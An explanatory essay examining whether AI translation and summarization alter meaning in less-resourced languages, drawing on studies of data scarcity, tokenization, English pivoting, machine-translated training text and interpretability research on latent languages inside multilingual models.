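# Do AI translation and summarization change the meaning of less-resourced languages?

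## What it means to preserve meaning across languages

Machine translation uses software to turn a text in one language into a text in another, and automatic summarization uses software to shorten a text. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, do both, often in one step. For example, a user can paste in an Urdu news report and ask for a three-sentence summary in English. That user usually cannot read Urdu, so they cannot tell from the summary whether the report's meaning has changed. Researchers have therefore tried to measure whether meaning changes, at which step it changes, and whether the changes are random or tend in one direction.

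*Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026) reports that Google translates around a trillion words a month, with more than a billion monthly users and almost 250 languages. Microsoft's service for businesses, Azure Translator, covers more than 100 languages, and its June 2026 release lets customers choose between a dedicated translation system and a large language model for each request. People also use chatbots for translation and summarization. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University digest of data from June 2025, reports that translation, editing, and drafting summaries and arguments together make up two-thirds of writing requests.

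### How a model translates and summarizes

A large language model generates text by computing a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, based on all the text so far. To get a translation, the user supplies an instruction and the source text. The model converts each fragment into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer adjusts a fragment's numbers based on the fragments around it, so the "bank" of a river ends up with different numbers from the "bank" that lends money. The last layer produces the probabilities, which the software uses to pick the next word or fragment. It then adds that to the text and repeats the process.

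An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. Training places the embeddings of texts the model treats as similar close together, like towns with similar coordinates on a map. If training has gone well, a Swahili sentence and its English translation have nearby embeddings, which is a large part of why one model can work in many languages. But the distance between embeddings reflects what the model treats as similar, and a Swahili speaker might judge similarity differently.

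The system produces a summary through the same cycle, with a different instruction. The same probabilities determine which parts of the source are included, and no separate component judges which are essential. The basic cycle also doesn't include a comparison of the finished text with the source, though a developer can add one. Colliander (2026) reports in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* that François Yvon of the French research organization CNRS doubts that systems of this kind can become fully reliable, because what is probably right can still be wrong.

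### What makes a language less-resourced

The probabilities come from training text, and languages differ enormously in how much of it they have. A less-resourced language has little digital text available for training and testing models, even if many people speak it. Pashto, for example, is less-resourced despite having tens of millions of speakers. English accounts for about half of online content and no other language for more than 6%, according to *AI Transcription and Translation in Journalism* (2025), a research briefing from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation.

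Most researchers call less-resourced languages "low-resource", and they use the label loosely. In *ABAQUS*, Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) found it applied to 1,073 languages, with anywhere from a few hundred to more than a billion speakers. *The Zeno's Paradox of ‘Low-Resource’ Languages* (2024) lists four things that definitions draw on: a language's social and political standing, its human and digital resources, artifacts such as data and linguistic descriptions, and its speakers' say over the technology. Massoud and Ahmadi tried to replace the label with a score from 0 to 100, which combines text collections, models, tests, grammars, dictionaries and translated text. Of the 8,168 languages they assessed, 73.6% scored below 10 and only 2.4% scored above 50.

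The resource that matters most directly for translation is parallel text, meaning the same sentences in two languages. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that covers more than 1,600 languages, and sorts languages by how many parallel documents (mostly single sentences) exist. A language is high-resource above 50 million documents, mid-resource above one million, low-resource between 40,000 and one million, extremely low-resource below 40,000, and zero-resource below 1,000. Two of these thresholds match clear shifts in translation quality, one at one million documents and the other at around 40,000, which is roughly a Bible plus one other source. Some languages with almost no parallel text still translate well, probably because they closely resemble a language that has plenty.

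Yao writes that Google Translate supports 95% of the world's population, but its 250 languages are less than 4% of the roughly 7,000 in use. These figures can both be true because most people speak a small share of the world's languages. Alastruey and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of people use one of the 200 most common languages as a first or second language. Support for a language also doesn't guarantee good translation. Meta's system translates out of about 1,600 languages and into about 1,200 with what its developers call "non-trivial performance", but they say it understands just over 400 "sufficiently well".

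### Faithfulness and five kinds of meaning shift

Faithfulness is the degree to which an output preserves the meaning of its source, without additions, omissions or changes. Specialists in machine translation have long distinguished adequacy, or how much of the source's content survives, from fluency, or how well-formed the output is in its own language. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, trace this distinction back to 1993. Faithfulness is close to adequacy but also covers tone and emphasis.

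Any difference in meaning between source and output is a meaning shift. Five kinds come up repeatedly:

- Omission: "Two soldiers took him away, and one of them was my cousin" becomes "Two soldiers took him away."
- Addition: a witness letter that ChatGPT had translated from Arabic reached a British asylum tribunal with a closing offer to adapt it to "a formal affidavit format", as Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, recounts.
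- Substitution: a woman described abuse by "mi jefe", colloquial Spanish for "my father", and the translation read "my boss", a case from Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond’s language rights interventions*.
- Change of register, the level of formality: a work email in ordinary relaxed English, carried over literally into Korean or Japanese, can come out rude.
- Change of framing, the choice of what to stress and how to describe it: a report says that nurses struck over unpaid wages and that clinics closed for a day, and the summary leads with the closures and mentions the wages last.

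Every stated fact in the framing example stays true, which makes changes in framing the hardest kind to mark as errors. Omissions are also harder to judge in summaries, which are meant to leave things out. An omission counts against a summary only if the missing part would have changed what a reader understood from the source.

A translation error's size is a poor guide to its effect on meaning. Colliander cites a medical translator who found the Greek letter μ, for "micro", translated as "milli", which multiplies a dose by a thousand. Many corrections, however, don't change the meaning. Colliander also reports a study of 119 Wikipedia articles across ten language pairs in which human translators changed 27% of the AI's text before publication, but only 5 to 6% of the errors had altered the meaning. A raw error count can therefore overstate how often meaning changes, and it counts a dosing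 error the same as a clumsy phrase.

### Why some change is unavoidable

No translation preserves everything, because languages differ in what speakers must specify. English "you" can mean one person or several, a man or a woman, a friend or an official. In many languages, the speaker must specify at least one of these. A translator who has only the English sentence must guess, and Alastruey and colleagues point out that the resulting mistranslations come from missing information rather than a lack of skill. When they commissioned translations, they gave the translators whole paragraphs and notes on the setting, the people involved, the register and the tone. Translating into English drops these distinctions in "you", so a system that translates between two other languages through English can lose them permanently.

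Professional translators work from a brief, a set of instructions on what the translation is for, where it will appear and who will read it. Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues note in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* that people who use translation software often don't know that a brief matters. Translators also correct for flaws in the source, for instance by clarifying a sentence that bad punctuation has made confusing. They disagree about their duties. Some insist on preserving the text's precise meaning and form at all costs, others put the client's instructions first even if that means changing the text, and others treat translation as a way to challenge injustice, which may include refusing the job.

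A machine's output should be compared with the work of a competent human translator who has the same source and brief, rather than with a perfect copy of the meaning. The output is unfaithful to the extent that it departs further from the source than the human version does. Two human versions would be better than one, because the difference between them gives some idea of how much competent translators vary.

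For less-resourced languages, even this baseline can be hard to get. Alastruey and colleagues describe a common pattern in which older people speak the community's language natively and know their country's official language, while younger people are more likely to know English but speak the community's language less well. A translator between K'iche', a Mayan language, and Spanish may be easier to find than a good one between K'iche' and English. A test that requires English may therefore compare the machine with an unreliable human translator.

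### Three claims that need separate evidence

Critics of AI translation tend to conflate three claims: that models make more errors in less-resourced languages, that these errors are biased in one direction, and that readers cannot notice them because the output is fluent. Any one of these claims could be true even if the other two were false.

A claim about error rates needs a comparison in which competent bilingual graders apply one standard to the same texts, processed by the same model in several languages. CNTI cites a study of AI-translated international news in Tanzania in which about 13% of sentences contained mistranslations, ambiguities or missed cultural details, but without the same articles in another language, such as French, it is unclear whether 13% is high. Meta's results are closer to the comparison needed, because they cover the same Bible passages in 1,560 languages and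 show quality rising with the amount of parallel text, but the grading was automatic. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* used human linguists, who made 655 evaluations of how three models answered refugees' questions in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Kurdish Sorani. The answers were less accurate than in English, with the widest gaps in Kurdish Sorani and Pashto. Because the models were answering questions rather than translating, the gap reflects both their command of the language and their knowledge of the subject. The models tested (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small) are also well behind the current ones.

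A translation system can make many errors without leaning in one direction. Suppose graders find 200 sentences whose translation is either milder or harsher than the source. If 100 went each way, the system is unreliable about tone but has no lean. If both directions were equally likely, the milder count would fall between about 86 and 114 roughly 95% of the time. A split of 160 to 40 would therefore be a directional shift, meaning that the changes go one way more often than chance would produce. Human translators may soften things too, so their versions need the same count before the shift can be attributed to the machine. Researchers have applied tests like this to sentiment, values and framing, but gender is the clearest example. When a language has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", a translation into English usually has to pick one, but any consistent pattern in those choices comes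 from the model. CNTI reports that models have consistently made doctors men and nurses women, though less so as they improve.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether readers notice translation errors in an experiment with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. Each visitor read four short Spanish messages with English translations, rated each translation, and picked which of two pictures matched the message. The second and third translations contained errors. In one, a sentence about stepping on letters and signs in many languages became "Write letters and signs of many languages", which pointed visitors toward a wall of sticky notes instead of a decorated floor. Visitors with high proficiency in Spanish detected every type of error. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not changed meaning, and those with none detected no type of error.

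That result is better evidence that readers cannot notice errors than that fluent output is the reason. The visitors without Spanish missed even the clumsy sentences, which English speakers had spotted when the researchers checked their materials. The researchers attribute much of the problem to people having no strategy for judging a translation. Only 63 participants had no Spanish, and Spanish is a well-resourced language. Other evidence suggests that fluency matters. Carpuat and colleagues cite findings that clumsy wording lowers trust more than wrong meaning does, although wrong meaning can mislead more. DeepL, a translation company, concedes in *Should you still care about translation quality?* that there are "few errors that a non-expert would spot at first glance". The company offers this as a sign of how good AI translation has become, but the description would also fit output full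 of well-hidden errors.

### One pronoun in an asylum claim

Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) gives Uma Mirkhail's account of a case she took on in 2020. Mirkhail translates Afghan languages for Respond Crisis Translation, a network that works with migrants and asylum seekers. A Pashto-speaking woman who had fled Afghanistan said in her interviews that she went through one event alone, but her written statement seemed to place other people there with her. A US judge denied her asylum because of the discrepancy. When Mirkhail went through the documents, she found that an automated translation tool had changed "I" to "we". Respond Crisis Translation adds that the tool did this throughout the affidavit, and the network says it later helped to win the case.

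The translation substituted a single word, and the resulting English was perfectly good. The judge noticed that the statement didn't match the interviews, but to someone who didn't know Pashto, the obvious explanation was that the woman had changed her story.

The account comes from the translator and an organization that campaigns for human translators. Neither version names the tool, and the events predate ChatGPT. The case shows what one altered pronoun can do, but there is little evidence of how often this happens. The founder of Respond Crisis Translation told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that one of the group's translators had estimated machine translation caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on. Google replied that it rigorously tested each of the 133 languages it then supported.

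Newer tools are now used in the same setting. In the British case that Lee describes, from October 2026, the witness had asked his daughter to compare ChatGPT's English with his Arabic. She and the solicitors who filed the letter still missed the stray sentence, though nobody argued that the translation had distorted his evidence. Summaries are harder for the person concerned to check. The UK Home Office uses AI to summarize asylum cases, and Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published the same month, found that the department does not tell claimants this. The department's own subject experts checked 0.3% of the summaries it generated between April and July.

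## How scarce data and English pivoting lose meaning in translation

Translation quality rises with the amount of ordinary web text in a language, as well as with the amount of parallel text. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested 53 models for the translation company RWS. Each model translated the same 100 English sentences into 29 languages and back, and three smaller models graded how much of the meaning survived. The researchers compared these grades with each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers widely use for training. English makes up 41% of the archive, while Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, make up about 0.0001% each. The correlation between the grades and the logarithm of the share was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect straight line, so each tenfold drop in share goes with a roughly equal drop in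 quality.

Tagalog has around 80 million speakers but only a small share of web text, because the Philippine internet is mostly in English. Investment also matters, and the leading labs put dedicated work into Korean and Arabic even though both have smaller shares than Czech. Burkert and colleagues also found that the gap between languages narrows with successive model releases, so error rates from 2024 or 2025 probably overstate how much meaning current models lose.

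### Narrow sources and rare senses

For many languages, the largest parallel text is the Bible. It exists in over 2,000 languages, and its numbered verses make the translations easy to align. In the training data that Alastruey and colleagues describe, Bible text covers about 1,600 languages, while the main group of other parallel collections covers about 500. Dictionaries supply some of the missing data, but mostly as words without surrounding sentences.

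A model that has learned a language mainly from the Bible has seen few examples that would help it translate a legal statement or a vaccination leaflet. Alastruey and colleagues warn that biblical language is often old and formal, and that a model trained to generate it will sound unnatural and make mistakes. Their quality figures are also based on Bible passages, the kind of text these models were mainly trained on, so an asylum statement would probably score lower.

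Scarce data also pulls translations toward common meanings. Take "mi jefe", the phrase that became "my boss" instead of "my father". Suppose it means "boss" in 95% of its uses in the training text and "father" in the other 5%. Suppose the rest of a woman's statement describes her childhood home, which the model has learned to treat as ten-to-one evidence for "father". The odds of "father" rise from 5 to 95 to 50 to 95, a probability of about 34%, so a model that picks the likelier word still writes "boss". If it had learned to treat the same clue as fifty-to-one evidence, the probability would be about 72% and the translation would be right.

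A model needs many examples of a word's rare meaning to learn how much weight to give the clues that point to it, and a less-resourced language has few. Its errors therefore tend to replace the rare meaning with the common one. Facts can change in a similar way. In one translation that Alastruey and colleagues checked by hand, a 5-euro coffee at Starbucks in the Swedish sentence became a 5-dollar coffee in English, probably because English text usually gives Starbucks prices in dollars.

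### Words in pieces

Models read and write text in fragments called tokens. A common way to build the list of tokens is to start with single characters and repeatedly merge the neighboring pair that occurs most often, until the list reaches a set size. Most of the text used for counting is English, so English words take up much of the list. A common English word is usually one token, while a word in a less-resourced language may be split into many.

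Where a word is split can affect how easily a model learns its meaning. In Swahili, "watakuja" means "they will come" and "hawatakuja" means "they will not come", so "ha" marks the negation. A tokenizer (the software that does the splitting) trained on a lot of Swahili might give "ha" its own token, while one trained mostly on English might produce "haw", "atak" and "uja". The model would then have to learn from fewer examples that "haw" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

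Splitting words into more pieces also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If it got each token right 99.5% of the time, independently of the others, it would produce a 20-token sentence without a mistake about 90% of the time. If the same sentence took 60 tokens, that would fall to about 74%. The real difference is probably smaller, because the later pieces of a word are easier to predict than a whole word.

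Some languages translate badly despite having more than a million parallel documents. Alastruey and colleagues suspect that tokenization explains some of these cases, since the languages may have rare scripts that the tokenizer represents poorly. They based this hypothesis on inspecting the unusual cases by hand and did not measure the effect. In response, they expanded their system's vocabulary to 256,000 tokens and changed how it splits text in underserved scripts.

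### Omissions, invented details and the wrong language

When a model has seen little of the source language, its output depends more on what is normal in the target language. It may drop an unfamiliar word because the sentence reads well without it, or add a detail that isn't in the source because it fits a familiar pattern. If the target language is the one with little data, the model may switch to a related language that is better documented. Text in a language other than the one requested is called off-target output. Once the first few words are in the wrong language, the most likely continuation is more of that language.

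In *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), from Tianjin University and the Chinese company Alibaba, searched for such failures. They had four commercial models translate about 4 million English sentences into 11 languages. Three models flagged suspicious translations, and five professional linguists checked them. The resulting set contains 5,435 hallucinations, the researchers' term for invented additions, endless repetition, untranslated text and output in the wrong language. In one example, "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs" became a Chinese sentence in which the speaker had bought the box on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site.

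Wu and colleagues tested 17 models on the 5,435 source texts, each chosen because a model had already failed on it. Most of the models hallucinated on 33% to 58% of the texts, and one small model reached 84%. These rates are useful for comparing models, but the rate on the ordinary text that the researchers started from is closer to what a user would have seen. That rate peaked at about 0.24%, for passages of fewer than 50 characters. It was lowest between 100 and 499 characters and rose again in longer passages.

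Models often wrote Spanish when they should have written Portuguese, and Chinese when they should have written Japanese. Confusion with Korean, which has its own script, was much less common. This suggests that a small language with a large, similar neighbor is at particular risk of being replaced by that neighbor in a model's output, but the study cannot confirm this because all 11 of its target languages are well-resourced.

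Evidence on less-resourced languages is older or less exact. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) reports hallucination rates well above 10% in some translation directions, mainly between less-resourced languages and out of English, but it tested systems several generations behind today's. In 2026, Alastruey and colleagues still found many models that could interpret a less-resourced language but could not write it "with even remote similarity to the target". Very few of the translations they collected from French into Zarma, a language of Niger, or from English into Plains Cree were good. Models that should have written Egyptian Arabic often wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. This may be partly because training text in an Arabic dialect is sometimes labeled only "Arabic".

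The direction of translation also affects who can notice a failure. A Zarma speaker who receives garbled Zarma can see that something is wrong, but a French official who receives a translation from Zarma gets French that reads normally even if the meaning has changed.

While looking for sentences that current models still get wrong, Burkert and colleagues found a form of omission, which is not among the four failures that Wu and colleagues counted. They tried 133 candidates in seven languages, from Czech to Kinyarwanda. Numbers, dates and idioms mostly came back intact, including several kinds of text that had caused trouble in 2024 and 2025. The models most often lost who did what in passages about two people of the same gender. Burkert and colleagues give the example of "she dismissed his concerns", which comes back as "the concerns were dismissed". A court reading a witness statement would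 need to know who dismissed them. The loss appeared in well-resourced and less-resourced languages alike, so scarce data cannot be the only cause.

### What an English pivot loses

A system that uses English as a pivot language translates the source text into English, then translates the English into the target language. The second step has no access to the original, so it cannot use any distinction in the source that English lacks.

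Translating through English can lose the difference between two kinds of "we". Indonesian uses "kita" when "we" includes the person addressed and "kami" when it doesn't. Tok Pisin, a national language of neighboring Papua New Guinea, makes the same distinction with "yumi" and "mipela". *If you can distinguish, you can express* (2025), a paper on mathematics and language, explains that linguists call this clusivity. Suppose an Indonesian nurse writes to a patient across the border that "kami" will go to the clinic tomorrow, meaning the nurse and some colleagues. In English this becomes "We will go to the clinic tomorrow." The system must then choose between "yumi" and "mipela" when it translates the English into Tok Pisin. If it chooses "yumi", the patient will think they are supposed to go too.

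Information theory, the mathematics of communication, can put a number on this loss. If one option has probability *p* and the other has probability 1 − *p*, the missing information is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

and the unit is the bit. When the two are equally likely, *H* is exactly one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Nothing in the English sentence can supply that answer, however good the second step is.

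If "kami" is right 80% of the time, the loss falls to about 0.72 bits, because a guess is more likely to be right. In 100 such sentences, 80 would need "kami" and 20 would need "kita". A system that always picks the more common meaning makes 20 errors, all of which exclude someone the writer included. A system that picks at random in the same 80-to-20 proportion makes 32 errors on average, 16 in each direction. A developer who looks only at the number of errors will prefer the first system, even though its errors all shift the meaning in the same direction.

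The surrounding text can sometimes restore the missing information. If the nurse's next sentence is "Please stay at home until we get back", the patient is clearly not part of "we". A system can use this clue only if it translates the whole message at once rather than sentence by sentence. Translating directly from Indonesian to Tok Pisin would avoid the problem, but training a system to do this well takes parallel text in those two languages, and there is far less of that than of text pairing either language with English.

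Words for relatives cause similar trouble. In Indonesian, the parents of a husband and the parents of a wife are "besan" to each other. English has no equivalent, and the nearest word, "in-laws", covers many relationships that Indonesian has separate words for.

### Formal "you" and gender-neutral pronouns

Urdu has three words for "you". "Tū" is intimate, "tum" is familiar and "āp" is respectful. Bengali has a similar set: "tui", "tumi" and "āpni". A direct translation could usually keep the level of respect, but translating through English turns all three words into "you". If the three were equally likely, this would lose log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information. A petition that addresses a judge as "āp" in Urdu could end up using "tumi", the word for friends, in Bengali. Titles such as "Your Honor" might prevent that mistake, but a short text message often has no such clue.

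When a source sentence uses a gender-neutral pronoun such as the Indonesian "dia", translating it through English adds a gender that the source didn't specify, unless the English uses the singular "they". If the final language is Swahili, the added gender disappears again because "yeye" covers both genders. Arabic marks gender on verbs and adjectives as well as pronouns, so the guess can spread through the whole sentence, and readers can mistake it for something the writer specified.

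English creates the reverse problem with nouns, because "president" has no gender but the French translation needs one. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) describes experiments from 2021 in which translation systems disproportionately produced the masculine "président" rather than the feminine "présidente". The result shows how a default arises, but those systems predate ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how common the default is now. CNTI more recently observed that such defaults are weakening, but it gives no rate.

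### Where English still sits in the middle

Explicit pivoting is still used partly because it needs fewer models. Translating directly among 50 languages, including English, involves 2,450 directions, while translating the other 49 into and out of English involves only 98. Mozilla, for example, built Firefox's translator largely from models that pair English with one other language, so it translates a Polish page into Portuguese by way of English. Large commercial services rarely publish which route they use for a given language pair. Chatbots normally translate directly from the source without writing an English version in between, though they may still work through English internally.

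A system can translate directly between two other languages and still depend on English for its training data. Alastruey and colleagues use texts that people translated from English into more than 100 languages, along with 4,000 English words and short phrases translated into 173 languages. When the English text uses "we" and the target language has two words for it, the translator has to work out from context which one fits. Without context, the translator has to guess, and that guess becomes training data.

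People also translate through a pivot language, and it isn't always English. Meta's team, for example, used Spanish for K'iche' and Mískito. The choice affects which distinctions survive. K'iche' has a polite "you", which can be kept in Spanish as "usted" but is lost in English. But Spanish "nosotros", like English "we", doesn't show whether the listener is included.

### When translations become training data

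Much of the text that models learn from in less-resourced languages may be machine-translated. For *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) collected 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages from web crawls between 2017 and 2020, and grouped those that were translations of each other. The average sentence belonged to a group of 8.6 languages in the ten languages with the least data, compared with four in the ten with the most.

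Sentences that existed in many languages were shorter, more predictable and less well translated than those in few. An automatic quality score averaged 74.5 for sentences in two languages and 68.3 for those in eight or more. When the researchers looked up a sample of the widely translated sentences, most came from low-effort articles, such as six tips for new boat owners. They believe that people produced these articles in English to earn advertising money and then translated them in bulk.

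Thompson and colleagues conclude from this that machine translation makes up a large fraction of the web in less-resourced languages. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because they did not identify machine-translated pages one by one and their quality scores cover only English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. The developers of ParaCrawl, another web collection, gave them some supporting evidence. They reported that simple rules for removing the output of common translation plug-ins also remove most of the parallel text ParaCrawl gathers in less-resourced languages. The crawls are at least six years old, and the amount and quality of machine translation online have changed since then. The problem also depends on a translation tool existing, so each language added to a popular tool becomes exposed to it.

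Wikipedia is commonly used to train multilingual models and to build tests for them, and *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) found quality problems in editions of all sizes. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) flagged 44 of the 106 Swahili articles in its sample (41.5%) as created by bots or with Wikipedia's own translation tool, compared with 7% or less in most European editions. A flagged article isn't necessarily bad, since an editor may have corrected the translation.

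*Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* reproduces the September 12, 2025 decision in which Wikimedia's language committee agreed to close the Greenlandic edition. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible, and machine translation had frequently filled them with nonsense. The only active administrator, who had academic expertise in the language, had been deleting the nonsense. Eurac Research's *Greenland* adds that many pages looked like plausible Greenlandic to outsiders, and warns of a "doom loop" in which bad translations train the next translation system.

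Developers could try to filter such text out, but current models may not help much. Burkert and colleagues tested models on grammar questions that linguists had chosen for their difficulty. The best model scored 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models mostly erred by accepting ungrammatical sentences.

The bad Greenlandic articles are documented, but the rest of the loop is a prediction. Neither account of the closure measures whether those articles made a model's Greenlandic worse.

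### Will rare forms disappear?

Vanmassenhove predicts more broadly that languages will lose variety from within. In any language, a few words are very common and most are rare, and the rare ones form the "tail" of the paper's title. Models tend to produce common forms even more often than people do. When their output becomes training data for the next model, rare forms appear less often in that data, and the cycle repeats.

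How much a language loses this way depends on how much new human writing is in the training data. Suppose, as an invented example, that a grammatical form makes up 1% of human text, and each model uses it 80% as often as it appeared in that model's training data. If every new model trained only on the previous one's output, the form would fall to about 0.1% after ten rounds and keep shrinking. If half of the training text were always new human writing, the form would settle at about 0.83% of the training data. If only a tenth were, it would settle at about 0.36%. A language with few people writing online is therefore at greater risk of losing such forms than English is.

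Some experiments support the mechanism. In the 2021 work that Vanmassenhove describes, the feminine plural "présidentes" disappeared completely when systems were trained on machine output. In other experiments, the least likely words and events disappeared first when models were trained repeatedly on their own text. It is still unknown whether this is happening to whole languages outside the laboratory. Vanmassenhove presents the paper as a position paper, assumes without showing that minority languages will suffer most, and accepts that some researchers would see the same change as useful standardization.

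Other results are more encouraging. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) cites studies of Arabic, Indian languages and multilingual models in which training on machine-translated text worked as well as training on native text. These studies measured how the models later performed on other tasks. A model can do well on many tasks without needing a word like "présidentes", so the results don't rule out the loss that Vanmassenhove describes. According to the paper, it was also unclear whether the results would hold for larger models.

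For a language with almost no parallel text, refusing all machine translation could also do harm. Alastruey and colleagues deliberately trained Meta's system on about 135 million synthetic sentences covering more than 2,000 languages. The standard method pairs a sentence that a person wrote in the less-resourced language with a machine translation of it into a larger one. The system then learns to write the smaller language from the human sentence, and the machine's mistakes stay on the input side. But when someone machine-translates an article into Greenlandic, the mistakes are in the Greenlandic itself.

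## Whether multilingual models work through English internally

A chatbot can translate Indonesian into Tok Pisin without writing any English. It could still lose the difference between "kita" and "kami" if its internal computation reduced both words to something like the English "we". Since 2024, researchers have looked for English inside multilingual models, and most have found it in some form. They disagree about whether the models use English words as an intermediate step or concepts that are close to those words. This matters because only a model that uses the words would necessarily lose distinctions that English lacks.

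### Reading a model's middle layers

The models in these studies have roughly 30 to 80 layers. A token's hidden state is the list of numbers that represents it at a given layer. In the largest version of Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023, each hidden state has 8,192 numbers.

Normally, only the last layer's hidden state becomes a word. The model multiplies it by an output matrix, a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and this gives every token a score. Because hidden states have the same length in every layer, researchers can also do this to a state from the middle of the model. They call this technique the logit lens. For layer *l*, the formula is

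*p*ₗ = softmax(*W* · norm(*h*ₗ))

where *h*ₗ is the hidden state, "norm" rescales it to a standard size, *W* is the output matrix and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, so a token that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely. The result is what the model would produce if it skipped all the remaining layers. The language whose words best match the hidden states partway through is called the latent language.

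*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to use the logit lens to look for a latent language. In one example, Llama-2 was given four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word "fleur" with the translation left blank. The last layer correctly ranked "花" first. In the middle layers, the top word was "flower", although the prompt contained no English.

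### Llama-2's detour through English

Wendler and colleagues tested Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). English made up 89.7% of the models' training text, German 0.17% and Chinese 0.13%. The researchers asked the models to translate a word, repeat a word, and fill in a word missing from a sentence. They chose 139 Chinese, 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words whose beginnings would distinguish them from their English equivalents.

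On the translation and fill-in tasks, the Chinese results followed the same pattern in all three model sizes. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability. The probability of the English word then rose sharply around the middle and declined again, and the Chinese word overtook it near the end. In the largest, 80-layer model, English dominated from about layer 41 to layer 70.

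Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 works in concepts that are "biased toward English" because it saw so much English in training, but they stop short of concluding that it translates into English and then out of it. The logit lens can read only the part of a hidden state that lines up with the rows of the output matrix. On the researchers' scale, this part stayed at around 20% until layer 70, then rose to about 30% as Chinese became dominant. The logit lens therefore missed most of what the middle layers held, which could have included context or the language to be written.

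In the repetition task, the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English word or even before it, whereas in the other languages English usually rose first. Every Chinese word was a single token, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is smaller when a language has its own tokens for whole words. Less-resourced languages rarely have such tokens, so their detour may be larger, but the researchers didn't test any of these languages.

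### Nouns and verbs pass through English more than grammar does

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) tested full sentences, which are closer to ordinary writing than single words in a fixed pattern. They had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the model's layers before the model wrote the word itself. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the nouns "eau", "lac" and "soleil" first appeared as "water", "lake" and "sun", but the grammatical words "du" and "le" did not appear in English first. Across the four models, nouns and verbs often passed through English. In Llama-3.1 and Aya-23, prepositions, articles and conjunctions seldom did.

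In Mandarin, 71% of words passed through English in Google's Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Schut and colleagues list Gemma as trained on English alone and Aya on 23 languages, so the difference between those two fits the idea that training on more languages reduces reliance on English. They also suggest that larger models rely on English less, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Aya has half as many parameters as Llama-3.1 and still had the lowest figure.

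These percentages count how often an English word appeared, but the model may not have used it. To test whether English affected the output, Schut and colleagues used steering, which means adding a list of numbers to a hidden state to change the output in a chosen way. To steer a model toward love, for example, a researcher can subtract the hidden state for "hate" from the one for "love" and add the difference to the model's hidden state as it writes. Schut and colleagues did this for 72 target words. They counted an attempt as successful if the sentence contained the target word and did not break down into repeated words or nonsense.

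Steering lists made from English text generally worked best, even when the prompt and the output were in another language. For instance, a list made from English steered a German sentence more easily than one made from German. Schut and colleagues conclude that the models choose their main words in a space centered on English. Another explanation is that the models have seen far more English, so English examples give a cleaner measurement of a concept that all the languages share. The lists made from different languages were fairly similar, which fits both explanations.

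### Japanese-trained models have two latent languages

If English dominates because of the training data, different data should produce a different latent language. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three models of the same size. Llama-2's training text was 0.1% Japanese. Swallow is Llama-2 with further training on text that was 90% Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from the start on equal amounts of English and Japanese.

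When producing Japanese, Llama-2 went through English, Swallow through a mixture of English and Japanese, and LLM-jp mainly through Japanese. The researchers also tested French and Chinese, which were not main training languages for any of the models. LLM-jp's middle layers gave more probability to English when the output was French, and to Japanese when it was Chinese. Swallow also used both English and Japanese, but it gave more probability to English, and one of its translation results did not fit the pattern.

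A model's latent language therefore depends on its training data and need not be English. LLM-jp also seems to have worked through whichever of its main languages was closer to the output language. If that holds more widely, models might process a less-resourced language through a similar, better-resourced language instead of English, putting at risk the distinctions that the better-resourced language lacks. However, Chinese and Japanese share many written characters, so the result may reflect shared script as much as meaning.

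### The last layers control the output language

In *LINGUAMAP*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers that determine which language a model writes in. In Alibaba's Qwen-3-32B, English dominated the decoded words until about layer 55, whatever the language of the prompt, and the probability of the intended language rose only after that. The researchers also compared hidden states for the same question in English and in five other languages. On a scale where 1 means two states point in the same direction, the middle layers scored close to 0.99 for Spanish and French and just under 0.9 for Hindi. These figures need a baseline because two unrelated questions may also score high.

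Qwen often answered correctly but in the wrong language. On a multiple-choice exam, it answered in the intended language 45% of the time when the whole prompt was in that language. When only the question was in the intended language and the instructions were in English, this fell to 8%, although accuracy rose from 52% to 61%.

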